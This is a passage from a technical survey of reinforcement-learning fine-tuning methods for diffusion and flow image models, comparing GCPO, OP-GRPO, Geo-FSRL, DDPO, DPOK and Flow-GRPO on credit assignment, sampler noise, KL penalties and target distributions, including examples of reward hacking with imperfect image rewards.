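Luo and colleagues' method, GCPO, keeps the final reward for every step but treats several consecutive steps as one action. For a chunk of $n$ steps, it replaces the separate probability ratios $\rho_t$ with their geometric mean,

$$\rho_\text{chunk}=\Big(\prod_{t\in\text{chunk}}\rho_t\Big)^{1/n},$$

and clips that. To choose the chunks, it measures how much the noisy image changes at each step, relative to its size, and starts a new chunk where this measure switches between rising and falling. It then divides the longer chunks further.

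Grouping steps into chunks of equal size doesn't change the first update on a batch, because all ratios equal 1 and the gradient is the same average over steps as in Flow-GRPO. Chunking can help only by smoothing the ratios in later updates or by using chunks of unequal size, which gives more weight to steps in the shorter chunks. Neither mechanism identifies which step was responsible for the reward.

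The measured improvement is small. Luo and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev for 150 steps with each method, using the same hyperparameters and HPSv3, a newer preference score, as the reward:

| Method | HPSv3 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 13.80 |
| Flow-GRPO | 14.90 |
| DanceGRPO | 15.08 |
| MixGRPO | 15.13 |
| TP-GRPO (rewards for individual steps) | 15.21 |
| GCPO | 15.24 |
| GCPO, favouring noisier chunks | 15.37 |

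The headline gain of 43% compares the last row with Flow-GRPO. Plain GCPO's improvement over the original model is 12% larger than DanceGRPO's. Fixed chunks of two, four, eight and 16 steps scored 15.12, 15.08, 15.17 and 15.14, with no clear trend. The tables don't include variation between runs. The methods used the same number of training steps, but not necessarily the same GPU time. In a user study with 40 prompts, people chose an image from one of the two GCPO versions 72.5% of the time. Random choice would give 67%, because two of the three images came from GCPO.

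These scores also provide little information about the late steps, because in evaluation the tuned model ran only the first 30 of 50 steps and the original model ran the last 20. Switching models this way is a technique from *MixGRPO* that limits reward hacking.

Favouring the noisier chunks raised HPSv3 but sometimes damaged the structure of the image. It also lowered the score on DPG, which tests how well images follow detailed prompts, from 86.6 to 85.1. In a separate test, training on only the earliest, noisiest quarter of the trajectory improved the reward fastest but became unstable after about 60 steps.

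### Reusing old samples

Flow-GRPO discards its images after each round, including rare successes on hard prompts. *OP-GRPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) saves the best trajectory from each group in a buffer, with at most one per prompt. In later rounds, some groups consist of one saved trajectory and $G-1$ new ones. Stored rewards decay over time so that newer trajectories replace older ones.

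A saved trajectory comes from an older model, so its probability under the current one is different. The obvious correction puts the older model in the denominator of each step's ratio, but clipping then measures the distance from a model many rounds old. This clipped more than 40% of the reused samples. OP-GRPO instead keeps the usual ratio for clipping and multiplies the whole trajectory's objective by

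$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{p_\text{old}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)}{p_\text{saved}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)},$$

where $p_\text{old}$ is the model at the start of the current round and $p_\text{saved}$ the model that made the trajectory. The clipped share falls to 11.8%.

Late steps are a problem here too, because their Gaussians are so narrow that a slight change in the mean makes an old sample extremely improbable, and a few such steps can dominate the product. OP-GRPO therefore keeps only the earlier part of a saved trajectory and regenerates the rest with the current model. Training became unstable without this truncation and diverged without the correction.

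Zhang and colleagues describe the corrected update as unbiased, but the product accounts only for the change of model, not for the selection of the best trajectory from each group. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 24 lies about two standard deviations above the average, so the trajectories in the buffer have higher rewards than the older model typically produced.

The benefit is mainly speed. Zhang and colleagues report that OP-GRPO matched Flow-GRPO's final score in 34.2% of the training steps, averaged over the three tasks, and ended 1.17% higher. Their table suggests a smaller saving. After 1,020 steps, OP-GRPO scored 0.88 on GenEval, well ahead of Flow-GRPO's 0.68 but still below Flow-GRPO's best score of 0.95. If Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 within its 1,600 steps, OP-GRPO needed more than 64% as many steps to match it. The same reasoning gives more than 45% on text rendering and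 PickScore. These figures count steps, not GPU hours, but a step should take about as much compute in both methods because most of the images are still newly generated.

### Models that take only four steps

Developers can train a fast image model to imitate a slow one, so that it needs only a few large steps. Flow-GRPO's random step works poorly at that size. A general stochastic step from time $t$ to an earlier noise level $s$ has the form

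$$x_s=(1-s)\,\hat x_0+b\,\hat x_1+k\,\epsilon,$$

where $\hat x_0$ and $\hat x_1$ are the network's estimates of the clean image and the noise, and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. For the noise in $x_s$ to have the right strength, $b^2+k^2$ should equal $s^2$. With $a=0.7$, $t=0.75$ and $s=0.5$, Flow-GRPO's step leaves noise of amplitude 0.66 instead of 0.50.

An earlier method called Flow-CPS satisfies the condition but leaves the split between old and fresh noise to trial and error. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning*, derive a split from the KL divergence. A change $\Delta v$ in the network's velocity changes the step's distribution by $\tfrac12 G^2\lVert\Delta v\rVert^2$ nats, where

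$$G=\frac{t(1-s)-(1-t)\,b}{\sqrt{s^2-b^2}},\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad b=\frac{s^2(1-t)}{t(1-s)}.$$

In the example, the best split keeps 0.17 of the estimated noise and adds 0.47 of fresh noise. Clipping acts on the step's distribution, while the deployed sampler uses only the velocity. A small $G$ is useful because it lets the velocity change more before clipping takes effect. Wu and colleagues also divide each step's policy loss by $G$. For Flow-GRPO's own step, $G$ is the factor that He and colleagues cancel, so with equal steps the two weightings agree up to a constant.

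On a four-step version of Qwen-Image, their method, Geo-FSRL, raised HPSv3 from 12.17 to 14.05. Flow-CPS reached 13.90 with the best of four settings, and Flow-GRPO reached 13.62. The weights account for the lead over Flow-CPS:

| Method | HPSv3 without loss weights | HPSv3 with loss weights |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-CPS | 13.69 | 13.90 |
| Geo-FSRL | 13.61 | 14.05 |

Without the weights, the derived split did slightly worse than the tuned one. The gain is in final reward at an equal number of updates. Computation was probably similar, because the methods generated images in the same way, with one random step per trajectory. Five people compared 20 pairs of images and gave Geo-FSRL 58% of their overall preference votes against Flow-CPS, but there were too few votes to rule out chance. Geo-FSRL's lead was larger on a four-step video model, where its main preference score reached 9.24, compared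 with 8.15 for Flow-CPS and 7.29 for Flow-GRPO.

### Training on the forward process

*Advantage Weighted Matching* adds fresh noise to a finished image at a random level $t$ and applies the ordinary pretraining loss multiplied by the image's advantage $A$, so it doesn't need step probabilities.

This changes how credit depends on the noise level. If the network already predicts the average clean image for its own samples, the weighted loss pushes its prediction at $x_t$ in the direction

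$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\,(x_0-\hat x_0)\mid x_t\big]=\mathrm{Cov}(A,x_0\mid x_t),$$

the covariance between advantage and clean image among the images that could have produced $x_t$. Near the end of denoising, $x_t$ almost determines $x_0$ and the push vanishes. In the Gaussian example with reward $r(x)=x$, the covariance falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the clean sample, in exact proportion to the correction that the reward-tilted target requires at each noise level.

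Of these remedies, the method has the largest reported reduction in GPU hours relative to Flow-GRPO. Negative advantages need care, because the squared error can grow without limit when training pushes a prediction away from its target. DiffusionNFT, a 2026 method by Zheng and colleagues, also trains on the forward process. When Wu and colleagues adapted it to their four-step image model, the reward deteriorated early and the images had visible pixel noise. Wu and colleagues stress that this result applies only to their adaptation.

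### How much noise should the sampler add?

Liu and colleagues varied Flow-GRPO's noise level $a$ on the text-rendering task. With $a=0.1$, the reward rose slowly. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 brought no additional benefit. Even higher noise levels ruined the images, so every reward was zero and training failed.

Adding too little noise during sampling leaves training with little variation to compare. At $t=0.5$ with ten steps, the standard deviation of the added noise is 0.032 for $a=0.1$ and 0.22 for $a=0.7$. If the images in a group start from different noise, most of the variation in reward at $a=0.1$ comes from the starting noise and can't be credited to any denoising step.

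The step formula causes at least part of the failure at high noise. In the earlier single-picture example with $a=0.7$, a step from $t=0.9$ to 0.8 left noise of amplitude 0.87 instead of 0.80. The same step leaves 0.99 with $a=1$ and 1.46 with $a=1.5$, so at these settings it makes the image noisier.

Experiments with a different formula support this explanation. *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (Sheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measures noise on a scale $\eta$, where 0 is the deterministic sampler and 1 is the standard diffusion sampler. Flow-GRPO's $a$ corresponds to $\eta=a/\sqrt2$, so its preferred setting is only about $\eta=0.5$. Sheng and colleagues trained successfully with $\eta$ between 1.0 and 1.5 ($a$ between 1.4 and 2.1), using a step that keeps the total noise at the right level. Their models and rewards also differed from Flow-GRPO's,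 so the formula may not be the only reason for their success.

They ran DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 training steps at each of three settings, with ImageReward as the reward. The scores afterwards were:

| | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.32 | not reported |
| $\eta=1.0$ | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| $\eta=1.2$ | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| $\eta=1.5$ | 0.77 | 0.91 |

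With the same number of steps, raising the noise moderately above the standard level helped, but a larger increase did not. The three settings differed much less when PickScore was the reward.

### Training with noise, deploying without it

In these DDPO runs, the deterministic sampler always produced images with lower ImageReward values than the stochastic sampler used in training. The proof that the two samplers produce the same distribution of images requires the network to give the true score function at every noise level. Tuning on a reward for the final image does not ensure this, because changes at different steps can offset each other under one sampler but not the other.

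Sheng and colleagues first calculate the gap in expected reward in a simple case. The data follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, the reward is $-(x-1)^2$, and tuning can adjust only one number, which shifts the samples. If the forward process runs for time $T$ and only adds noise, the gap is at most about $1/(2T)$. If it also shrinks the data, as in standard diffusion models, the gap is at most about $e^{-T^2}/2$. For $T=3$, these limits are 0.17 and 0.00006. Tuning can change a neural network in far more ways than this single shift.

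The bound for general networks assumes that the score is smooth and bounded. The distance between the two samplers' distributions then grows at most in proportion to $\eta^2$ for large $\eta$, and so does the reward gap if the reward function is also smooth. The constant of proportionality depends on how smooth the tuned network is, which is hard to measure. The bound therefore explains why very high noise is risky but does not predict the gap for a particular model.

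The experiments give actual sizes. Sheng and colleagues trained with PickScore at $\eta=1.2$ until the model collapsed, and subtracted the deterministic sampler's score from the stochastic one's:

| Training steps | 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,476 (collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward gap | 0.160 | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.564 |
| PickScore gap | 0.115 | 0.167 | 0.178 | 0.129 | 0.090 | 0.907 |

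A gap existed before any tuning, so finite steps and an imperfect score must cause at least some of it. The ImageReward gap then nearly disappeared during tuning, which supports the usual practice of training with noise and deploying without it. Sheng and colleagues say that the gaps consistently narrow during training, but the gap in PickScore, the reward used for tuning, widened for much of the run and ended only slightly below its starting value. Both gaps then jumped when the model collapsed.

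In a second experiment, they tuned FLUX.1 with MixGRPO on several rewards at once. The gap shrank towards zero on both rewards they tracked, and with $\eta=1.2$ the deterministic sampler consistently scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed sampler used for training.

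## Which distribution do the three methods aim at?

The images a tuned model produces depend partly on how well its training went. To find the distribution that an objective favours, suppose that training is perfect: the network can represent any denoising step, samples are unlimited, and the updates converge. The KL-regularised problem then leads to the reward-tilted distribution $p^*$. DDPO, DPOK and Flow-GRPO each solve a somewhat different problem:

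| | DDPO | DPOK | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Expected reward | Expected reward minus weighted KL | Group-normalised reward minus weighted KL |
| KL term | None | Every step, along the current model's trajectories | Every step, along the current model's trajectories |
| Baseline | Average reward for the prompt | None, or a learned value function | Average reward of the group |
| Division by standard deviation | Yes | No | Yes |
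| Training sampler | Stochastic, 50 steps | Stochastic, fixed variances | Stochastic, 10 steps |
| Optimum | The highest-scoring image for each prompt | Roughly the tilted distribution, with a tiny β | A tilt whose strength differs between prompts |

### DDPO's optimum

DDPO (Black et al.) maximises only expected reward. The optimum therefore puts all the probability for each prompt on the highest-scoring image, apart from any noise the sampler adds in its last step. When the reward favours small files, that image is close to a blank square, whatever the prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards does not change the optimum, because it only rescales that prompt's gradient.

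Since clipping acts only within a round, what keeps a DDPO model away from the blank square is that somebody stops the run.

In one idealised case, stopping early gives exactly the tilted distribution. Suppose that training changes the log-probability of every image at a rate equal to its advantage. After training for a time $u$,

$$\frac{d}{du}\log p_u(x) = r(x) - \mathbb{E}_{p_u}[r] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_u(x) \propto p_\text{pre}(x)\,e^{u\,r(x)},$$

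which is the tilt with $\beta = 1/u$. A method called the natural gradient has this property when the model can represent any distribution. DDPO uses ordinary gradients, which favour outputs that are already common. In the lighthouse example, with photographs at 70%, watercolours at 25% and engravings at 5%, suppose the model stores one adjustable log-weight per image type. The ordinary gradient for each weight is the type's probability times its advantage. That gives 0.16 for watercolours and 0.08 for engravings, so watercolours gain faster at first even though engravings have twice the reward. A DDPO run stopped early thus has no simple target distribution.

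### Starting noise that training cannot change

DPOK and Flow-GRPO have a KL term, so they look like methods for reaching $p^*$. But all three methods draw the starting noise $x_T$ from the same Gaussian before and after tuning. Training changes only what happens next. The objective is therefore an average over starting points:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_T)}[r(x_0)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_{0:T-1}\mid x_T)\,\|\,p_\text{pre}(x_{0:T-1}\mid x_T)\big)\Big].$$

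A fully flexible model can solve the problem for each $x_T$ separately. Each solution is a tilt with its own normalising constant, which is the exponential of the soft value of that noise:

$$p(x_0\mid x_T) = p_\text{pre}(x_0\mid x_T)\,\frac{e^{r(x_0)/\beta}}{e^{V_T(x_T)/\beta}}.$$

Averaging over the starting noise gives the distribution of finished images:

$$p(x_0) = p_\text{pre}(x_0)\,e^{r(x_0)/\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\text{pre}\big[e^{-V_T(x_T)/\beta}\,\big|\,x_0\big].$$

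The last factor should be constant, but in general it is not. It is smaller for images generated from initial noise that tends to lead to high reward, so those images are less common than the tilt requires. *Adjoint Matching* calls this the *initial value function bias*. Anil and colleagues attribute it to using the trajectory KL instead of the final-sample KL.

The lighthouse pictures show how odd the result can be. Take the earlier case in which 10% of pictures pass through a pattern of lines and become engravings or watercolours, while the other 90% pass through soft patches and become photographs or watercolours. Suppose now that the starting noise alone decides between lines and patches. With $\beta=1$, the two optima are:

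| | Pretrained | Tilted distribution | Optimum with fixed starting noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (reward 0) | 70% | 40.0% | 50.7% |
| Watercolours (reward 1) | 25% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Engravings (reward 2) | 5% | 21.1% | 7.3% |

The pretrained model makes one engraving for every five watercolours. With fixed noise, the optimal model makes about one for every six, even though engravings have the higher reward. No choice of $\beta$ in the tilted distribution could produce this decrease, so a developer cannot correct the bias by adjusting the KL weight.

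The bias is simpler in the one-dimensional Gaussian example with $\beta=0.5$, where the tilted distribution is $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the starting noise and the finished sample under the pretrained sampler. Given $x_T$, the finished sample has mean $\kappa x_T$ and variance $1-\kappa^2$. Tilting a Gaussian by $e^{2x}$ moves its mean by twice its variance, so the samples overall follow

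$$\mathcal{N}\big(2(1-\kappa^2),\,1\big).$$

The mean is 1.5 when $\kappa=0.5$, 0.38 when $\kappa=0.9$, and zero when $\kappa=1$, where tuning achieves nothing. *Adjoint Matching* makes the same point about noiseless samplers, where $x_T$ determines the image and any change would make the divergence infinite.

The case $\kappa=0.5$ also shows why maximising the objective gives the wrong distribution. Reaching $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ would require a trajectory KL of 2.67 nats, although the KL between the final and original sample distributions is only 2 nats. After the penalty, the objective would be 0.67, lower than the 0.75 at a mean of 1.5.

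The variance can be wrong as well. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) solves the Gaussian case for a reward that falls with the square of the distance from a chosen point. The paper studies steering at sampling time, but sampling with the exact soft value from unchanged noise gives the same distribution as the optimum above. If the chosen point is 1 and $\beta=0.5$, the paper's formulas give $\mathcal{N}(0.80,\,0.20)$ for the correct tilt and $\mathcal{N}(0.43,\,0.37)$ when $\kappa=0.9$, so the samples move too little towards the chosen point and stay too spread out.

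### Samplers that forget their starting noise

If the finished sample is independent of $x_T$, every starting point has the same soft value and the bias disappears. *Adjoint Matching* calls such a sampler *memoryless*. For flow matching with $t=1$ at pure noise, its recommended noise schedule is

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}.$$

The noise is infinite at the start, which removes the dependence on $x_T$, and falls to zero at the finished image. Dandapanthula and Boffi point out that starting with infinite noise is numerically unstable, so in practice developers use a milder schedule.

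In the limit of small steps, the original diffusion sampler of Ho and colleagues has the memoryless schedule. With their settings, the correlation between the starting noise and the final sample is about 0.006 for unit-variance data, so the bias is negligible. *Adjoint Matching* criticises DPOK for never relating its result to the tilted distribution. This is a fair criticism of the analysis, but Fan and colleagues describe their method for this kind of sampler. To the extent that they sampled with its full noise, fixed starting noise caused little bias.

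Flow-GRPO uses the noise schedule $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$ with $a=0.7$. This has the same shape as the memoryless schedule, which has $a=\sqrt2\approx1.41$, but about half the amplitude. In theory, that is still enough noise to make the final sample independent of the starting noise. *Adjoint Matching* gives a general condition for a schedule to be memoryless, and any $a>0$ satisfies it if the sampler starts exactly at $t=1$ and takes infinitely small steps.

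A real sampler cannot start with infinite noise. Suppose it starts at $t=1-\tau$ instead. For unit-Gaussian data, Dandapanthula and Boffi's correlation formula gives

$$\kappa = \left(\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+(1-\tau)^2}}\right)^{a^2/2} \approx \tau^{a^2/2}.$$

With $a=\sqrt2$ the exponent is 1 and the correlation is tiny. With $a=0.7$ the exponent is only 0.245, so the correlation falls very slowly as $\tau$ shrinks. The means that a perfectly tuned model reaches, where the tilt requires 2, are:

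| Noise level | Start at t = 0.9 | Start at t = 0.99 | Start at t = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| a = 0.7 (Flow-GRPO) | 1.32 | 1.79 | 1.93 |
| a = 1.41 (memoryless) | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

These figures assume infinitely small steps. Flow-GRPO takes ten large steps, so its results differ and depend heavily on how the program handles the first one. If the program caps the noise by replacing $1-t$ with 0.1 at $t=1$, ten equal steps leave a correlation of about 0.29, and the tuned model loses about 8% of the intended shift. The bias is therefore probably modest for Flow-GRPO's usual setting in a case as simple as this one, but a sampler with very little noise would hardly respond to tuning.

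Sampling from the tuned model with a deterministic (ODE) sampler adds a second bias. *Adjoint Matching* proves that the ODE produces the tilted distribution only if training used $\sigma_t=\sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$ exactly. Other noise schedules may also make the final sample independent of the starting noise, but tuning with them breaks the relation between velocity and score that makes the ODE and SDE samplers agree.

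The Gaussian example shows the size of this effect. With infinitely small steps and a start at $t=1$, the optimal correction for noise level $a$ gives a mean of 2 under the SDE. Running the same network as an ODE gives

$$\text{ODE mean} = \frac{4}{1+a^2/2}.$$

This equals 2 when $a=\sqrt2$ but about 3.2 when $a=0.7$, so in the second case the deployed model would overshoot the target as if the KL weight had been 0.31 instead of 0.5. Dependence on the starting noise has the opposite effect. Starting at $t=0.99$ gives means of 1.79 under the SDE and 2.17 under the ODE. The two errors partly cancel there by coincidence.

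Sheng and colleagues analyse a gap between samplers that has a similar cause. However, their objective penalises the KL divergence on the final sample, so the tilted distribution is the optimum under the training sampler at any noise level.

*Adjoint Matching* says that fine-tuning must use the memoryless schedule, while *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) describes it as a sufficient condition and offers a training loss for other schedules. These statements are compatible because they concern different requirements. A developer who keeps the training sampler for deployment needs only independence from the starting noise, which a range of schedules provides, but switching to another sampler afterwards requires the exact memoryless schedule.

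Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, that a penalty on velocities restricts the route to an image and affects the distribution of images only indirectly. This objection holds for any model partway through training. With a memoryless sampler, however, restricting the route does not bias the optimum, because the ideal model reaches each image by the same routes as the pretrained model and so incurs no extra penalty for them.

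### What a step does to later penalties

Independence from the starting noise would lead to the tilted distribution if DPOK and Flow-GRPO followed the exact gradient of their objectives. Neither method does. Write $k_t(x_t)$ for the KL divergence between the tuned and pretrained steps from $x_t$. The total penalty is

$$K(\theta) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(x_t)}\big[k_t(x_t)\big].$$

The weights $\theta$ affect this sum in two ways. They change the divergence at a given state, and they change which states the sampler visits. The product rule gives a term for each:

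$$\nabla_\theta K = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta k_t(x_t)\big] + \sum_s \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{s-1}\mid x_s)\sum_{t<s}k_t(x_t)\Big].$$

The second term has the form of a policy gradient. It makes a step less likely if large divergences tend to follow it. Fan and colleagues leave this term out to save computation, having found that the first term alone performed well. Liu and colleagues begin from an objective that sums rewards and penalties along the trajectory, and its exact gradient contains the same term. But the loss they optimise treats the sampled states as fixed when differentiating the divergence, so the term disappears there too.

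To see what this changes, let $U(x_{s-1})$ be the average reward of the images that the tuned model makes from $x_{s-1}$. Without the second term, a step receives credit for this reward but no blame for later penalties. A fully flexible model then settles at

$$p(x_{s-1}\mid x_s) \propto p_\text{pre}(x_{s-1}\mid x_s)\,e^{U(x_{s-1})/\beta}.$$

The correct rule uses the soft value instead of $U$. Under the ideal policy, the soft value equals the average reward minus $\beta$ times the expected remaining divergence from the pretrained model. Leaving out the divergence term therefore overvalues states that can lead to a high reward only if the policy moves further from the pretrained model.

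In the earlier example, noisy state A guarantees a reward of 1, while noisy state B has an even chance of 0 or 2. We now assume that the pretrained model enters each state half the time. At $\beta=1$, the best continuation from B reaches the higher reward 88% of the time. Its average reward is 1.76, and subtracting the divergence of 0.33 gives B's soft value, 1.43. The correct tilt therefore enters B 60.7% of the time. Using $U$ in place of the soft value raises this share to 68.2%, which makes images with the worst reward, 0, slightly more common than they should be, along with images with the best reward, 2.

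This error does not appear in the Gaussian example with a linear reward, because the expected later divergence is the same from every state. The error is probably small in real models when that divergence varies little between states, but Fan and colleagues' remark that the shortcut works is not a measurement of the bias. KLinR, which puts the penalty inside the reward, includes both effects but gives much noisier estimates.

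### A different temperature for each prompt

Flow-GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation $S$ of the group but does not divide the KL penalty. For one prompt, the average update with large groups is

$$\frac1S\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac1S\Big(\nabla\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta S\,\nabla D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big).$$

The *effective temperature* is therefore $\beta S$. Passaro and colleagues add a distributional penalty to a normalised advantage, and they note that the penalty is rescaled in a similar way.

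Dividing by $S$ makes $\beta$ independent of the reward's units, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies $S$ by ten and leaves the advantages unchanged. But prompts no longer share a temperature. With $\beta=0.04$, the earlier group of four images, whose standard deviation was 0.3, has an effective temperature of 0.012. A prompt whose images have a standard deviation of only 0.03 has an effective temperature of 0.0012. A reward difference of 0.1 would multiply the better image's probability relative to the worse one's by about 4,000 for the first prompt and about $10^{36}$ for the second. The tilt is therefore strongest for prompts whose images score most alike, where errors in the reward may be as large as the differences between scores.

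The temperature also changes during training, because $S$ is the spread of the current model's rewards. Take a reward of 1 for a picture that passes a check and 0 for one that fails, and let $q$ be the current pass rate. Then $S=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, and the normalised update no longer increases $q$ itself. It increases

$$\int\frac{dq}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}} = 2\arcsin\sqrt q.$$

As $q$ approaches 1, the slope of this function goes to infinity faster than the slope of the KL penalty. At $\beta=1$, the ordinary tilt would raise a pass rate of 50% to 73%, while the normalised update would raise it to 100% with very large groups and to about 99% with groups of 24. The smaller groups fall short because a group in which every image passes gives no reward signal, leaving only the penalty.

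At Flow-GRPO's $\beta$ of 0.04, this distinction makes little practical difference for a pass-or-fail check, because even the ordinary tilt would multiply the odds of passing by $e^{25}$. But a developer who raised $\beta$ to keep some variety would not get the distribution that the formula for $p^*$ suggests. Leaving out the division, as Choi and colleagues do, would give every prompt the same temperature but make the result depend on the reward's units again.

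### Weights too small to describe the result

Even without these biases, the published KL weights imply extreme target distributions. DPOK's single-prompt runs use a KL weight of $\beta=0.001$, at which one extra unit of ImageReward would multiply an image's density by $e^{1000}$, or about $10^{434}$. The multi-prompt runs use a tenth of that KL weight, so the factor would be $e^{10{,}000}$. A distribution tilted this strongly puts practically all its probability on the highest-reward images that the pretrained model can make.

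Such a small weight makes sense partly because divergences between image distributions are large numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 denoises a compressed image of $4\times64\times64 = 16{,}384$ values. Shifting each value by a tenth of a standard deviation adds 0.005 nats per value to the divergence, or 82 nats in total, even though the change might be hard to see. At $\beta=0.5$, the setting of the Gaussian example, the penalty for that shift would be 41 units of reward. ImageReward rose by only 1.64 in DPOK's "Four roses" run, so a weight of that size would have prevented almost any change. At $\beta=0.001$, the same gain offsets a divergence of up to 1,640 nats.

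The tuned models do not appear to have come close to these targets. Bhatnagar's tests of the public Flow-GRPO model found that the odds of a correct image rose about sixfold on average. An exact tilt on a pass-or-fail reward would produce that increase with $\beta = 1/\ln 6 \approx 0.56$. The nominal weight, multiplied by the largest standard deviation such a reward can have, is 0.02, which would multiply the odds by $e^{50}$. The comparison is rough because Bhatnagar's judges were not the training reward, but a gap this wide suggests that training length, clipping and the network's limits stopped the model before it reached a balance between reward and penalty.

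A weak penalty can still influence such a run. Many changes to a model have no consistent effect on the reward, so the reward gradient averages to zero in those directions and noisy updates move the model along them at random. Even a small KL gradient can pull the model back. The penalty would then be useful for limiting random drift, which has little to do with the tilted distribution.

A published weight also gives the penalty per nat only if the code computes the divergence as the formula does, and Chen and colleagues report that DPOK's code does not. Averaging over an image's 16,384 values can also introduce an error. If the code averages only the KL term, the true $\beta$ is smaller than the published one by a factor of 16,384. If it averages the log-probabilities as well, the balance between reward and penalty stays the same to first order.

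### The model that serves as reference

The tilted distribution also depends on what $p_\text{pre}$ means. In DPOK and Flow-GRPO, the penalty compares the fine-tuned and pretrained networks as they take the same kind of step from the same noisy image. So $p_\text{pre}$ is the distribution of images that the pretrained network generates with the training sampler, including its noise level and number of steps.

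Flow-GRPO tilts the distribution that the pretrained model produces with the ten-step stochastic sampler. The objective does not include the 40-step ODE sampler, which users would call the original model. In the Gaussian example, ten Flow-GRPO steps with the capped start described earlier produce a pretrained variance of 0.93 instead of 1, so training would tilt a slightly different distribution from the one the data define.

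Guidance changes the reference further. It makes the pretrained images less varied than the data, and the tilt keeps any imbalance this introduces among images with equal rewards. The guided prediction is also generally not the score of any single distribution with noise added, so the SDE and the ODE can produce different distributions of images even before tuning begins. The proofs in *Adjoint Matching* assume a perfectly trained base model whose velocity and score match, and a guided network does not meet that condition, however well it was pretrained.

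## What does the KL penalty gain in practice?

DPOK and Flow-GRPO use KL weights so small that the reward-tilted distribution describes their tuned models poorly. The case for the penalty therefore depends on experiments, mainly comparisons of models trained with and without it.

### What goes wrong without a penalty

Black and colleagues give two examples from DDPO, which has no KL term. When they kept rewarding large JPEG files, the animals in the images eventually disappeared and only noise remained. In another run, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, provided the reward. The tuned model learned to put text resembling the requested number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One sample shows eight turtles below the words "sixx ttutttas".

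The two failures have different causes. The file-size reward was accurate, since noise does compress badly, but it didn't require the image to still show an animal. LLaVA's reward was inaccurate because it gave a high score to a wrong count. A better judge would have prevented the turtle picture, but measuring file size better would not have kept the animals in the images.

A model can also lose variety while every image still looks good. In *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024) used DDPO to tune a model of human faces on the aesthetic reward. They generated 1,000 faces before tuning and 1,000 afterwards, using the same random seed. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, but on a two-dimensional map of image features, the tuned model's faces clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring face.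 A shift in this direction is expected, because DDPO's optimum is to generate only the highest-scoring image.

### Why an imperfect reward invites this

In tests by Fan and colleagues, ImageReward's ranking of two images matched people's preference only 65% of the time on complex prompts, compared with 50% for guessing.

A simple model shows what such a figure means for tuning. Suppose that the measured reward equals true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves among the pretrained model's images. If $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and quality, the reward ranks two random images correctly with probability

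$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Tilting by $e^{r/\beta}$ raises the average quality and the average error in proportion to their variances, so a fraction $\rho^2$ of the gain in reward is quality and the rest is error. ImageReward's 86% agreement on prompts about colour gives $\rho^2\approx0.82$, its 74% on counting gives 0.46, and its 65% on complex prompts gives 0.21. These figures somewhat underestimate $\rho^2$, because people also disagree with each other about which image is better.

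In this model, true quality rises more slowly than the reward but never falls. For quality to fall, the errors would have to grow where the images get worse, as they may when a learned reward scores images unlike its training data.

The KL penalty penalises images that the pretrained model would rarely have produced, regardless of their quality, so it helps to the extent that the reward is inaccurate on those images. It helps against pure noise and garbled captions, but not against a set of near-identical, attractive faces, because the pretrained model could have produced any one of them.

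### DDPO against DPOK

The first direct test of the penalty in this line of work used a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". Fan and colleagues trained DPOK on it with and without the KL term and scored 50 images from each model. The model trained with the penalty had high ImageReward and aesthetic scores, while the model trained without it made some of the oversaturated and misshapen rabbits mentioned earlier.

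Black and colleagues then ran DDPO, without any penalty, on DPOK's four prompts and compared the results with the published DPOK scores. DDPO did better across the board. Both methods trained low-rank adapters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward as the reward, but much else differed:

| | DPOK | DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Yes | No |
| Models | One for each prompt | One for all four prompts |
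| Images scored | 20,000 for each model | 20,000 for the one model |
| Images per round | 10 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0003 |
| Reward in the update | Raw | Normalised for each prompt |

DDPO outperformed DPOK even though it used about a quarter as many images per prompt. Any of the other differences could explain the gap, so the result doesn't show that the KL penalty was useless. DDPO's normalised reward is a strong candidate, because a learned baseline greatly improved DPOK's result on one of these prompts, and DPOK's main single-prompt runs apparently had no baseline.

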